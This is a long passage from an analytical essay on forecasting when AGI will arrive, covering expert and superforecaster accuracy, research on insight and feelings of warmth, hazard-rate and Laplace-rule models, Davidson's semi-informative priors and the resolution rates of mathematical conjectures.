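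Early forecasts concerned whole jobs or minds, while later ones mostly concerned test scores. Although Hinton was a leading expert writing at the beginning of the deep learning boom, his forecast was too early because it was about a job. In 2016, researchers' forecasts were too early for laundry and far too late for the Putnam mathematics competition. Errors in forecasts about mathematics are therefore probably a poor basis for correcting forecasts about physical work such as house wiring.

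Forecasters' expectations have also changed. The contestants in 2021 and the tournament participants in 2022 were surprised when language models improved much faster than earlier AI had. By the end of 2024, respondents to AI Digest's survey had seen this happen several times and allowed for it, and their benchmark forecasts were close on average. Raising those forecasts to make up for the errors of 2022 would have made them more accurate on Cybench and less accurate on SWE-bench.

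Mathematics is the exception, because forecasters repeatedly expected progress later than it came. They underestimated AI on the MATH benchmark in 2022, the olympiad in 2025 and the Millennium problems in 2026, each time after the previous miss had become widely known. AI systems went from school exercises to olympiad problems to research in a little over four years. One explanation for the misses is that each harder level looked to forecasters like a different sort of problem, since doing school exercises does not obviously lead to solving olympiad problems, or solving those to doing research.

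### Whether experts beat superforecasters

On the AI questions, the specialists in the 2022 tournament did clearly better than the superforecasters. The specialists gave the outcomes that occurred an average probability of 24.6%, while the superforecasters gave them 9.7%. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and the small differences could have been due to chance.

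The climate questions suggest a reason for the specialists' lead on AI. Specialists forecast that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters forecast $4.50, but the true figure was $7.50. Specialists expected machines to be capturing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million. The specialists expected faster progress than the superforecasters on both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology. Their lead on AI may therefore owe more to enthusiasm about technology in general than to special insight, but four AI questions are too few to tell.

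Both groups forecast far better than educated members of the public, but no better than two very simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that continues the existing trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many of the questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts greatly improved accuracy, but even the median did no better than continuing the trend. Expert judgement is therefore most useful when a trend is about to change, but that is also when it has been least reliable.

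AI systems may soon take over the job of forecasting. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, an AI won the quarterly Metaculus Cup for the first time in September 2026, and the Forecasting Research Institute had found in July that the best systems matched superforecasters. Developers can also give an AI only the information available before some past date and ask it to forecast what came next. In principle, this could test twenty-year forecasts without a twenty-year wait, but the language model inside the system has already been trained on text about what happened.

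### From a good year to a good date for AGI

There isn't much evidence that forecasters who are right about next year's benchmarks are also more likely to be right about AGI. In the tournament, the correlations between participants' accuracy on the 38 settled questions and their estimates of the chance of catastrophes by 2100 were all close to zero, but this comparison did not include dates for AGI. Epoch AI found that people with early and late HLMI dates did about equally well in 2025, which is more direct evidence but covers only one year.

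How well people forecast benchmark scores should be only weakly linked to when they expect AGI, because they can agree about the scores and disagree about what the scores imply. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize. At the time, Lifland expected AGI in about 2031 and Erdil thought it was several decades away. They disagree less about how fast scores will rise than about how much high scores indicate about progress toward AGI. Erdil could forecast every benchmark perfectly for five years and still not have to change his AGI date.

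Wiblin (2026) reports in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* that Metaculus's median date for a strong form of AGI moved from July 2031 to November 2033 during 2025. Yet benchmark scores that year rose about as fast as AI Digest's respondents had expected. Wiblin's explanation is that models trained to reason about mathematics and code had not become much better at messier jobs, such as booking a flight, and that much of their improvement came from longer and more expensive thinking that companies could not keep extending. He is not very confident in this explanation, because companies have usually found something new to scale up when the last thing stopped working. The AI Futures Project also moved its dates further into the future in 2025 for similar reasons, but by November 2026 it was moving them earlier again.

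A 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters could tell which events would happen 300 days ahead about as well as ordinary forecasters could at 60 days. But 300 days is far short of a date in the 2040s, which is more than 5,000 days away. A study of about a million settled questions on four forecasting platforms found that the crowd was generally well calibrated, meaning that events it called 70% likely happened about 70% of the time. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) notes systematic bias in some highly consequential areas.

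One question about AGI in the 2022 tournament had a deadline near enough to check. Participants estimated the probability that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave it 1% and the specialists 9%.

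## Experiments on whether people can sense a coming breakthrough

Hawkins's claim would be weaker if people working on a problem could feel a solution approaching, because a forecaster could then ask them how close they were. Psychologists have looked for this feeling in people solving puzzles.

### Feeling warm

Metcalfe and Wiebe (1987), in *Intuition in insight and noninsight problem solving*, gave people two kinds of problem. Insight problems are ones that people tend to solve by suddenly seeing them differently. In one, people had to explain how a prisoner escaped from a tower by dividing a rope half as long as he needed and tying the two parts together. The answer is that he split the rope lengthwise. The other problems took several steps to solve. In one, people had to measure exactly 77 ounces of water using four containers of other sizes.

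In Metcalfe and Wiebe's first experiment, 26 volunteers worked on insight problems and multi-step problems. Every 15 seconds they marked a short line, cold at one end and hot at the other, to show how near they felt to the answer. Among the 19 who gave usable ratings, warmth rose more gradually on the multi-step problems than on the insight problems. The second experiment tested 73 psychology students, replaced the multi-step problems with school algebra and allowed four minutes per problem. The 39 students with usable ratings grew steadily warmer in the last minute before a correct algebra answer, but on insight problems their ratings hardly moved until they had the answer. Metcalfe and Wiebe proposed defining an insight problem, for a given person, as one with "step-function" warmth ratings, a term Hawkins also uses.

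Before starting, the students had also ranked the problems by how likely they were to solve them and given a probability for each. For this part, 48 students had usable results:

| | Algebra | Insight problems |
|---|---|---|
| Average chance students gave themselves | 73% | 59% |
| Share they solved | 55% | 34% |
| Correlation between a student's own ranking and results | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| Correlation between the whole group's success rates and a student's results | 0.60 | 0.77 |

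A student who always ranked the problems they went on to solve above the ones they missed would have a correlation of 1, and random ranking would average 0. A correlation of 0.40 means that students ranked the solved problem above the missed one in about 70% of pairs. On insight problems they did so in about 54%, barely better than chance. They were overconfident about both kinds of problem and seemed more so about insight problems, though Metcalfe and Wiebe consider that difference fairly weak.

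The last row of the table is the most useful to a forecaster. The proportion of students who solved an insight puzzle predicted whether a particular student would solve it far better than that student's own feeling did. Forecasters of AGI have no such success rate to use, whereas the prisoner's rope puzzle had one because dozens of people had tried it.

Metcalfe found in 1986 that on 78% of the puzzles and anagrams people solved correctly, their warmth, or sense of getting close, rose by no more than one point on a ten-point scale before they had the answer. Warmth tended to rise more gradually before wrong answers, so on problems of this kind a growing sense of getting close was, if anything, a sign that the answer would be wrong.

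### Progress that solvers do not notice

Algebra and trick puzzles also differ in difficulty, number of steps and how much people enjoy them, and any of these could have affected the ratings in the 1987 study, as Metcalfe herself helped to point out. Hedne, Norman and Metcalfe (2016), in *Intuitive Feelings of Warmth and Confidence in Insight and Noninsight Problem Solving*, therefore used only one kind of problem. They showed 51 students in Bergen 32 short videos of magic tricks and asked them to work out how each was done and say whether the solution had come as an "Aha!". The "Aha!" solutions were more often right, and the students were more confident in them, but the warmth ratings beforehand did not differ between the two kinds of solution. The students rated each trick at most five times and could stop as soon as they had an answer, so fast solvers gave very few ratings in which a difference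 could appear.

Other experiments support the original finding. Kizilirmak, Serger and colleagues (2018), in *Feelings-of-Warmth Increase More Abruptly for Verbal Riddles*, found that people's feelings of warmth, their sense of being close to a solution, rose more suddenly when they solved riddles with an "Aha!" than without one. On balance, solvers seem to get little warning from their own feelings, at least with verbal puzzles.

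A solver may be making progress without sensing it. Ellis and Reingold (2014), in *The Einstellung effect in anagram problem solving*, tracked the eye movements of 60 students in Toronto who were looking for a five-letter word among six letters, one of which was a decoy. The students said that 69% of their correct answers had come suddenly. In the first half of each solved problem, they looked at the decoy as much as at the other loose letters. In the second half they looked at it less, and this was equally true when the answer came suddenly, so they had begun to discard the decoy before they felt they knew anything.

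Tabatabaeian, O'bi and colleagues (2025), in *An information-theoretic foreshadowing of mathematicians' sudden insights*, looked for similar signs in experts. They filmed about four hours of six mathematicians working alone at blackboards on Putnam competition problems, and noted 24 moments when someone said something like "Oh, I see!" They also recorded every shift of attention from one thing on the board to another, and measured how surprising each shift was, given the mathematician's previous 60 seconds of work. A shift's surprise is −log₂ *P*, where *P* is its probability, so a shift with a 50% chance scores 1 and one with a 25% chance scores 2.

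The average score was 1.07 at ordinary times and 1.23 shortly before an insight. It began to rise more than two minutes before the insight. One mathematician kept moving between a line she had drawn and a nearby list of numbers. About 30 seconds before an insight, she turned from the line to a triangle on the far side of the board, which she had seldom done before.

The effect is small, roughly the difference between a typical shift having a 48% chance and a 43% chance. The researchers also worked backward from known insights, which is much easier than predicting an idea while watching someone at a blackboard.

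They explain the effect with a simple model. A mathematician's understanding, *U*, runs from 0 (confusion) to 1 (insight) and changes at the rate d*U*/d*t* = *γI* − *F*. Here *I* is the push towards new ideas, *F* is the pull back to the original misconception, and *γ* sets the strength of the push. As *γ* rises slowly, confusion becomes less stable and understanding fluctuates more, though its average stays low. When *γ* reaches 0.26, the confused state disappears and *U* jumps. A gradual cause can therefore have a sudden effect with a warning beforehand, as with the kettle. But the model assumes that *γ* rises gradually. If the missing idea came from a colleague's chance remark, there might be no fluctuations to detect.

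### When to trust an expert's judgement

Researchers on expertise used to disagree about whether experts were competent. Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, argued that both sides were right about the experts they had studied. Psychologists who found flawed judgement had mostly studied people predicting human behaviour, while those who found skill had studied fields such as physics, where the subject matter is stable.

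Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, carried this further. Daniel Kahneman was known for showing that intuition misleads people, and Gary Klein for studying how well fire commanders rely on it. They expected to disagree and found that they mostly didn't. Experts' intuitions deserve trust under two conditions:

- (a) the environment is regular enough to offer reliable cues;
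- (b) the expert has had long practice in it, with quick and clear feedback.

Kahneman and Klein argue that expert intuition is reliable only when a situation offers regular cues and people have had the chance to learn them. Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions, and some can detect a dangerous infection before blood tests do. Stock pickers fail the first, because if public information reliably predicted a share's price, the price would already reflect it. Kahneman and Klein also stress that confidence is a poor guide to skill, since people without skill feel just as sure.

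Feedback can also mislead. An early twentieth-century physician is said to have had a gift for spotting which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, so his examinations could spread the disease and make his predictions come true.

Forecasts of when AGI will arrive do badly on the second condition, because no forecaster has yet seen it arrive. Armstrong and Sotala compared the task with a table of conditions that favour good expert judgement, based largely on Shanteau's work, and found that it clearly met only one, that people expect some errors. The feedback forecasters do get can mislead them, as feedback misled the physician, because every year without AGI seems to confirm that it is far away.

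The first condition is harder to judge, because benchmark scores rise fairly regularly but nobody knows which score, if any, marks the arrival of AGI.

Kahneman and Klein use the term fractionated expertise for real skill at some of a profession's tasks and none at others. Weather forecasters, for example, predict rain better than hail. An AI researcher may be excellent at guessing whether a training method will work but have no skill at predicting when AGI will arrive, and may not notice any difference between the two judgements. Armstrong and Sotala recommend breaking the problem into parts and practising on related questions whose answers become known. Forecasting tournaments now offer that practice, though mostly on questions that resolve within a few years.

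When the available cues predict an outcome only weakly, simple formulas usually do at least as well as people. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and psychology, in which formulas did better than professionals in 63, as well in 65 and worse in eight. Formulas do better mainly because they are consistent, whereas a doctor may judge the same case differently from one day to the next. But building a formula requires many similar cases and stable conditions, which a forecaster can have when predicting next year's benchmark scores but not when predicting AGI.

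Forecasts made under poor conditions can still be good. MIRI, a research institute concerned with the risks of advanced AI, points to a 1973 survey in which the most common answer to when computers would match adult human intelligence was "more than 50 years". That was much better than Minsky's and Simon's predictions from about the same time. It was also an easy answer to get right, because any date after 2023 would satisfy it.

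### Tetlock's political experts

The best evidence on experts who work without quick feedback comes from politics. In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock began collecting forecasts from 284 people who made a living by commenting or advising on political and economic trends. By 2003 he had 82,361 forecasts, and he published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Most questions offered three outcomes, such as a country's growth rising, falling or staying about the same, and the expert gave a probability for each.

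On average the experts did worse than someone who gave each of the three outcomes a one-third chance. They may still have known something, because overconfidence can cancel out a good deal of real knowledge. Suppose an expert always gives 90% to one outcome and 5% to each of the others, and the favoured outcome happens 60% of the time, nearly twice as often as chance. A common score for such forecasts adds up the squared gaps between the probabilities and what happened, so lower is better. The expert would average 0.695, and the person who always says one-third would get 0.667.

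Specialists' forecasts on their own subjects were no more accurate than those of other well-informed people, and less accurate than rules that extended recent trends. Tetlock did find that experts who drew on many ideas, whom he called foxes, forecast better than hedgehogs, who explained everything with one big theory. Hedgehogs did worst on long-range forecasts in their own field. Someone who has spent decades on one theory of the neocortex is a fairly clear example of a hedgehog.

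Kahneman and Klein concluded from Tetlock's work that the experts had an impossible task, because history is too complex to forecast. They ask what the twentieth century would have been like if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. "Impossible" now looks too strong for short-range questions, since Tetlock's later tournaments identified superforecasters, who predict political events well over several months, but it may still be right for forecasts that run for decades. AI's future could be easier to predict than a country's because computing power has followed long, fairly smooth trends. However, Tetlock's experts also had economic trends to work from and made poor use of them.

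### What "20 to 93 years" might mean

Kaj Sotala has suggested a way to learn something from experts' dates without believing them. The 2023 survey of AI researchers put a 50% chance of human-level AI about 23 or 92 years away, depending on the question. One participant in an online discussion took this as a sign that the typical respondent had not thought sensibly about the matter. Sotala answered that a researcher may understand very well what AI still lacks and be hopeless at turning that into a date. Forecasting is a separate skill, and an erratic forecaster can derive very different dates from the same sound understanding.

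On this reading, an answer like "20 to 93 years" often means that major pieces are missing, the researcher has no idea how to start on them, and somebody might work them out in what feels like a long time. An answer of up to five years means the main components exist and only fairly straightforward engineering remains. The other participant objected that judging the size of a gap and judging how long it takes to cross should be closely related skills. Sotala thought this was true if crossing the gap took steady work, but not if it took an insight.

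The neuroscientists' answers partly fit this reading. The 12 researchers whom the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre questioned described in detail what was missing but gave no number of years, which is about as close as anyone comes to reporting *M* without *P*. The 50 to 100 years that Hawkins heard at Redwood also sounds more like a way of saying that nobody knows how to start than a calculated estimate.

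The survey on brain emulation fits less well, because its respondents expected a worm's brain to be emulated decades before a mouse's, and a mouse's decades before a human's. If the only obstacle were a missing theory of how brains store information, it would delay all three about equally. The respondents were evidently also estimating, perhaps crudely, the extra work of copying a bigger brain.

Near-term forecasts are a bigger problem for Sotala's reading. In the Cybernews poll, some researchers who thought AGI had arrived or would arrive within five years also said it needs a fundamental breakthrough, so a near-term forecast doesn't always seem to mean that only engineering remains. Asking researchers directly what is missing, as Cybernews did, would be more reliable than inferring it from their forecasts.

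### From one solver to a whole field

The puzzle experiments lasted minutes and tested one person at a time, on problems that somebody had already solved. The students knew that a short answer existed. Researchers have worked on general intelligence for decades without knowing whether it has a solution, or whether that solution is short. The students also tended to be too optimistic, whereas the experts in the best-known stories of sudden breakthroughs were too pessimistic, so the laboratory results can't explain those stories by themselves.

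A field also has an advantage over a single solver because its members publish partial results. Ellis and Reingold needed an eye tracker to discover that someone was partway to an answer, but anybody could read in 2005 that the proof about gaps between primes was one step short. A field could therefore be easier to forecast than any of its members, provided somebody reads the results and judges them correctly. Knowing the results may not be enough, since Tao knew about the quasi-Riemann hypothesis when he guessed 2050.

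That advantage shrinks when researchers publish less, as nuclear physicists did in 1940 and the leading AI companies do now. Outsiders may therefore see the least of the work when seeing it matters most.

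## Probability models of unpredictable breakthroughs

A forecaster can work out a good deal from the hazard rate even when researchers in a field neither sense a breakthrough coming nor publish anything that points to one. The hazard rate is the chance per year that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet.

### A constant chance per year

The simplest assumption is that the hazard rate never changes, as with the radium atom. Call the rate λ and cut each year into *k* equal slices, so that the chance of a breakthrough in any one slice is λ/*k*. The chance of getting through *t* years without one is then (1 − λ/*k*) to the power *kt*. As the slices get thinner, this approaches exp(−λ*t*), so the chance of a breakthrough by year *t* is

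P(by year *t*) = 1 − exp(−λ*t*)

The median is the time at which this chance reaches one half, which is ln 2/λ, or about 0.69/λ.

The neuroscientists at Redwood typically told Hawkins 50 to 100 years. If the median is 75 years, λ is about 0.0092, or a little under 1% a year, and the chance of a breakthrough within 20 years is 17%. The middle 80% of outcomes ranges from 11 to 249 years.

Those figures are for an imaginary expert who knows the rate exactly. Thinking harder would not let this expert narrow the range, and an expert who gave a much narrower one would be overconfident. The breakthrough would fall between 50 and 100 years from now only 23% of the time, even though the median is in the middle of that period. So one well-informed person should report a spread over centuries for a single unpredictable step. This makes the disagreement in Hawkins's story harder to interpret. Each scientist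 gave only one answer, so some of them may have held much the same view and named different points within the same range.

A constant rate also means that the expected wait doesn't get shorter as time passes. After 30 years without a breakthrough, the median is still 75 years away. Similarly, someone who knew that the yearly chance of human-level AI was about 3.5% would be right to say every year until it arrived that the median was 20 years away, even though people joke that it has always been 20 years off. But that forecast becomes more doubtful as the years without success add up. If the median wait in 1965 was 20 years, the chance of still waiting in 2026 was about one in eight, so a forecaster should by now suspect that the rate was lower.

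### One step or many

It is easier to predict when progress will arrive if it needs several breakthroughs in a row than if it needs one that takes the same total time on average. If a breakthrough occurs at a constant rate and takes *a* years on average, the standard deviation is also *a* years. The variances of independent breakthroughs add up, so *k* of them in a row take *ka* years on average, with a standard deviation of √*k* × *a*. One breakthrough averaging 100 years has a standard deviation of 100 years. Ten averaging 10 years each also take 100 years in total on average, but with a standard deviation of about 32 years, because slow and fast ones tend to cancel out.

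In this table the average wait is always 100 years, divided equally among the steps:

| Steps | 10% chance by | 50% by | 90% by | Chance within 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | year 11 | year 69 | year 230 | 18% |
| 2 | year 27 | year 84 | year 194 | 6% |
| 5 | year 49 | year 93 | year 160 | 0.4% |
| 10 | year 62 | year 97 | year 142 | 0.005% |

Adding steps shortens the long tail, and it reduces the chance of an early surprise even more. Someone who believes that ten separate discoveries, each about ten years' work, stand between today's machines and AGI can be almost certain that AGI won't arrive in the next two decades. This only holds if the steps are of similar size. If nine take two years each and one takes 82, the standard deviation is back up to 82 years, because nearly all the variance comes from the longest step.

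Among the AI researchers who named years in Grace's 2023 survey, the median wait for a 90% chance of HLMI was ten times the wait for a 10% chance. In the table, that ratio is 22 for a single step and about 7 for two equal steps, so the typical researcher was roughly as unsure as someone who expects one or two unpredictable breakthroughs. The neuroscientists surveyed about human brain emulation gave dates about 50, 100 and 175 years ahead, which is what four or five equal steps would produce, though the questionnaire's cut-off at 2200 may have hidden a longer tail. The respondents presumably did not calculate their answers this way, but neither group's range of dates is absurdly narrow.

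The philosopher Toby Ord thinks many forecasters of AGI assume too much regularity. 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026) covers 14 common mistakes, including treating AI research as mere hill-climbing, a long run of small improvements. If he is right, the bottom row of the table is a poor guide to AGI.

### When nobody knows the rate

Now suppose the forecaster does not know λ, but thinks the yearly chance of a breakthrough is equally likely to be 5% or 0.5%, for an average of 2.75%. If 20 years pass without success, the average falls to about 1.8%, because the higher rate would probably have produced a breakthrough by then. After 50 years it is about 0.9%. The two candidate rates stay the same, but the forecaster has learned that the problem is probably hard. The distribution of possible dates also has a longer tail than a constant rate equal to the current average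 would give it.

The eighteenth-century mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a general version. He imagined someone who knows nothing about the world except that the sun has risen every day so far, and who starts by treating every possible daily chance between 0 and 1 as equally likely. For an event that has failed to happen in *n* years, the same reasoning gives a chance of 1/(*n* + 2) next year. The chance that it fails for *m* more years is

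(*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) × (*n* + 2)/(*n* + 3) × … × (*n* + *m*)/(*n* + *m* + 1)

Nearly all the terms cancel, which leaves (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1). The chance of success within *m* years is therefore *m*/(*n* + *m* + 1).

AI became a research field at a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College, so by 2026 researchers had been trying for about 70 years. With *n* = 70 and *m* = 10, Laplace's rule gives AGI a 12% chance within ten years. The chance reaches 50% after 71 years, in 2097.

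The rule gives implausible forecasts when *n* is zero. At Dartmouth, it would have given AGI a 50% chance in the first year and 91% within ten. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* points out that it would also have given the Gherkin, a London skyscraper finished in 2003, an even chance of collapsing in its first year. The rule leaves out people's knowledge that ambitious research rarely succeeds at once and that new buildings rarely fall down.

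The result can also depend on the unit of time. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, imagine two seismologists in a region that has had no earthquake for ten years. One treats the decade as a single trial and gets a 33% chance of an earthquake in the next decade. The other treats it as ten trials and gets 48%. Sevilla and Erdil correct this by setting the chance of an event within *t* years at *t*/(*T* + *t*), where *T* is the number of years so far without one. Both seismologists then get 50%. For AGI in the next ten years, the corrected formula gives 12.5%, almost the same as before, because the choice of unit makes little difference after 70 years.

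The formula also gives a longer tail. After 75 years of failure, the median wait is another 75 years, as it was for the expert with a known rate, but there is now a 10% chance that the event takes more than another 675 years, rather than 249. Early success is also slightly more likely, with a 10% chance of it within about eight years.

### Davidson's report

Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, tried to keep the logic of Laplace's rule but drop its implausible starting point. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956 and has since learned only how much effort people were putting into AI and that AGI had not arrived, and asks what that person should believe. It defines AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

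Davidson replaced the 50% chance of success that Laplace's rule assigns to the first year with a smaller chance, 1/*N*. In the simplest version of his model, the chance of success within *m* years, after *n* years of failure, is *m*/(*N* + *n* + *m* − 1). Setting *N* to 2 gives Laplace's rule. At the end of 2020, *n* was 64, and Laplace's rule gave a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. The chance is 4% if *N* is 300, Davidson's preferred value.

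Davidson chose *N* = 300 partly by comparing AGI with 11 ambitious scientific and technological efforts that had succeeded, in a median time of 75 years. Because this list left out failed efforts, he assumed only a 25% chance that a field like AI reaches such a goal within a century, which corresponds to *N* = 300. He also thought the first-year chance for AGI should be below 1 in 130, because technologies that transform work and society are so rare. By his estimate, scientists were pursuing perhaps ten transformative technologies in 2020, and if each had a chance much above 1 in 100 a year, such technologies should arrive far more often than they do. Davidson calls all these arguments fairly weak and thinks a reasonable person could differ from him by a factor of three or more.

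A year is also an odd unit for a trial when research effort keeps growing, so Davidson counted trials in two other ways. In one version, a trial is each 1% increase in the total years of work by AI researchers, and in the other, each 1% increase in the computing power used for the largest training run. Both had been growing unusually fast. The number of AI papers, for example, had grown by about 11% a year, compared with about 4% for American research effort as a whole. This growth meant more trials before 2036.

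| What counts as a trial | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1.5% | 4% | 9% |
| 1% more researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| 1% more computing power | 2% | 15% | 25% |

His overall estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 was 8%, allowing for a small initial chance that AGI is impossible. Other assumptions he found plausible gave estimates from 1% to 18%. His overall estimate for 2100 was 20%. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) calculates that his model gives a 10% chance by about 2044 and does not reach 50% this century.

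Davidson's model is most useful against the argument that AGI must be far off because researchers have failed to build it for so long. With *N* = 300, 64 years of failure lower the chance of success in the next year only from 1 in 300 to 1 in 364, because someone who already expected the job to take centuries learns little from a few decades without success. In this model, therefore, a chance of AGI by 2036 well below 5% has to come mainly from an initial belief that AGI would be extremely hard to build.

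Critics have attacked that starting belief. In the comments on the LessWrong version of *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"*, a reader called the idea of a first trial "utterly wrong", because AI research has no clear first attempt whose odds could be used to estimate those of later ones. Davidson in effect replies that the trials are a convenience and that only the resulting spread of probability over total effort matters. He found that a model with a sequence of necessary steps gave yearly chances within a factor of two of his own after about 50 years. That defence seems sound, but it doesn't help anyone choose *N*. One of the academics who reviewed the report called it the most serious attempt at the problem they had seen, but said they would not bet money on its conclusions. The reviewer also disliked expressing such deep ignorance as one probability. A coin known to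 be fair and a coin of unknown bias both have a 50% chance of landing heads, yet a person might reasonably treat bets on them differently.

Seen from 2026, the report's biggest weakness is that it ignores all evidence about how close AI is to AGI, as Davidson himself pointed out. He calculated that if AGI had not arrived by 2025, his estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 would fall from 8.0% to 4.6%. Much of that fall comes from having fewer years left. But the calculation counts the years of ChatGPT and the mathematics olympiad only as further failures to reach AGI, although progress in those years persuaded most forecasters to expect it sooner. Another weakness is his conservative assumption that the most expensive training run by 2036 would use $100 million of computing. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than that.

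Davidson meant his figure as a starting point, to be adjusted by anyone who has looked at actual AI systems. Two other Open Philanthropy reports examined what training such systems requires. A commenter on the forum thread *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* recalls that both pointed to much earlier dates.

### How long mathematical conjectures stay open

Mathematics is one of the few fields where we can check whether breakthroughs arrive at a constant rate, because people record when conjectures are posed and settled. AI Impacts collected conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia in 2014 and updated the list in 2020. Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* reports the share still open after any given number of years. The curve closely fits a constant rate of resolution with a half-life of 117 years, so an open conjecture has about a 0.6% chance of being settled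 in any year. The Millennium Prize problems had almost exactly the same rate up to the end of 2025.

If this is right, a conjecture that has been open for two centuries is about as likely to be settled next year as one that has been open for twenty years. That is a little surprising, because conjectures vary in difficulty and mathematicians should settle the easy ones first. The chance of settling a conjecture should therefore fall as it ages, as it does when λ is uncertain. Perhaps the growing number of mathematicians and the tools they inherit make up for this. Or the data may be misleading. Bergal warns that people may remember an old conjecture mainly because somebody eventually proved it, that especially hard problems become more famous, and that few conjectures have been open long enough to estimate the rate for very old ones well.

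Whatever the cause of the steady rate, it did not last through 2026. Quanta Magazine reported in August that many mathematicians were calling the new abilities of AI models a phase transition. Two days earlier, OpenAI had announced ten more advances by Astra, then unreleased, including solutions to three problems posed by Erdős. A jump in the rate supports Hawkins more strongly than any single proof does.

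The change has also complicated a test of Laplace's rule. Sempere (2023), in *Measure is unceasing*, listed 206 conjectures with the year each was posed, and planned to check a few years later whether the rule had predicted about the right number of solutions. For a conjecture open for a century, the rule gives a 4% chance of a solution within four years, and AI Impacts' constant rate gives 2%. At the constant rate, mathematicians would settle about five of the 206 by January 2027. If AI systems have settled far more, the count will mostly reflect progress in AI and will be a poor test of the rule.

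### Arguments for early and late dates

Hawkins used the step argument while expecting success in under 20 years. Others use it to argue that AGI is a long way off. The argument can't support both, and the formula for a constant rate shows why it supports neither. Calling a breakthrough unpredictable fixes the shape of the curve but leaves λ open:

| Chance per year | Median wait | Chance within 10 years | Chance within 20 years |
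|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 years | 39% | 63% |
| 1% | 69 years | 10% | 18% |
| 0.1% | 693 years | 1% | 2% |

An optimist and a pessimist could agree completely about how research advances and still choose different rows. A forecaster who can't choose should spread belief across them. With equal weight on all three, the chance of a breakthrough within ten years is 17%, and the chance that it takes more than a century is 43%. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Ord similarly argues that the right response to lasting expert disagreement about AGI is a broad distribution rather than a short or long timeline.

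Hawkins's own date rested on his belief that his team had already taken the step, so its value depends on how likely that was. Suppose a listener in 2019 put the chance of success within 20 years at 90% if Hawkins was right about his discovery, and otherwise at 17%, the figure for a median of 75 years. If the listener gave him a 10% chance of being right, the overall chance of success would be 24%. For the overall chance to reach 50%, the listener would have needed to give him about a 45% chance of being right, which is high for a theory that few other researchers had adopted.

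A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site popular with people who worry about AI risk, argues in the opposite direction. The writer thinks that nobody yet has the correct theory of intelligence and that AGI needs a series of discoveries, from basic theory to engineering. They therefore put the chance of AGI arriving before the end of 2035 at much less than 0.01%. They say they have no idea which year to name as a median, and tried picking one with a random number generator, which produced 2158 and then 2083.

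Those two positions can be consistent if AGI needs several breakthroughs. If it needed only one, arriving at a constant rate, a 0.01% chance in nine years would put the median about 62,000 years away. Another post on the forum lists six unsolved problems on the way to AGI, including learning continually, planning at several levels of detail and generalising to new situations. Suppose researchers work on all six at once, the problems are independent, and each is solved at a constant rate that gives even odds of a solution within 26 years. Each then has a 22% chance of being solved by the end of 2035. The chance that all six are solved by then is 0.22 to the sixth power, or about 0.01%, and it doesn't reach one half until about 2108, which is between the two random dates.

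So the pessimist's figure can follow from fairly ordinary beliefs about each problem, but only if the problems are separate. If one advance would solve all six, the chance by 2035 is 22%. Even a 1% suspicion that they are linked in this way raises the estimate from 0.01% to about 0.2%. A forecaster would need extraordinary confidence in the list to go as low as the writer did, and recent experience gives reasons to doubt the list. The post claimed that language models had made no progress on any of the six problems, which is hard to reconcile with Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, a test of coping with unfamiliar environments. Continual learning is a stronger example of something language models still lack.

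The contributor who gave the 0.01% figure also cites the physicist David Deutsch, who argues that nobody can predict the content of future knowledge, since predicting it would mean already having it. This is true of a discovery's content, but it does not rule out estimating the date. A police force can estimate how many of this year's burglaries it will solve without knowing who committed any of them. Estimating λ for AGI is much harder because AGI can be discovered only once, while there are thousands of burglaries. That difficulty comes from the shortage of comparable cases and would remain even if Deutsch were wrong.

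*Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* makes the pessimist's case more explicitly, by giving a probability to each thing that has to happen and multiplying them. This is a good discipline, but the product shrinks quickly. Ten requirements with a 60% chance each come to 0.6%, even though each is more likely than not. Including a requirement that is not strictly necessary therefore makes the estimate too low. One requirement, given a 40% chance, was that researchers invent training methods unlike anything in human learning, so that machines need not learn in real time. A commenter replied that people learn most physical skills from scratch within ten years, so machines that learned only as fast as humans would still have time before 2043. If the commenter is right, the 40% should be removed, which makes the estimate two and a half times as large.

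## Forecasts of general intelligence built on measured trends

Unlike Davidson's model, extrapolation takes account of how good AI systems have become. The forecaster picks a quantity that has grown steadily, decides what value it will have when AGI arrives, and works out the year it will reach that value. Anybody can check the current value and the growth rate, but forecasters have mostly had to guess the value at AGI.

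### The brain as a target for computers

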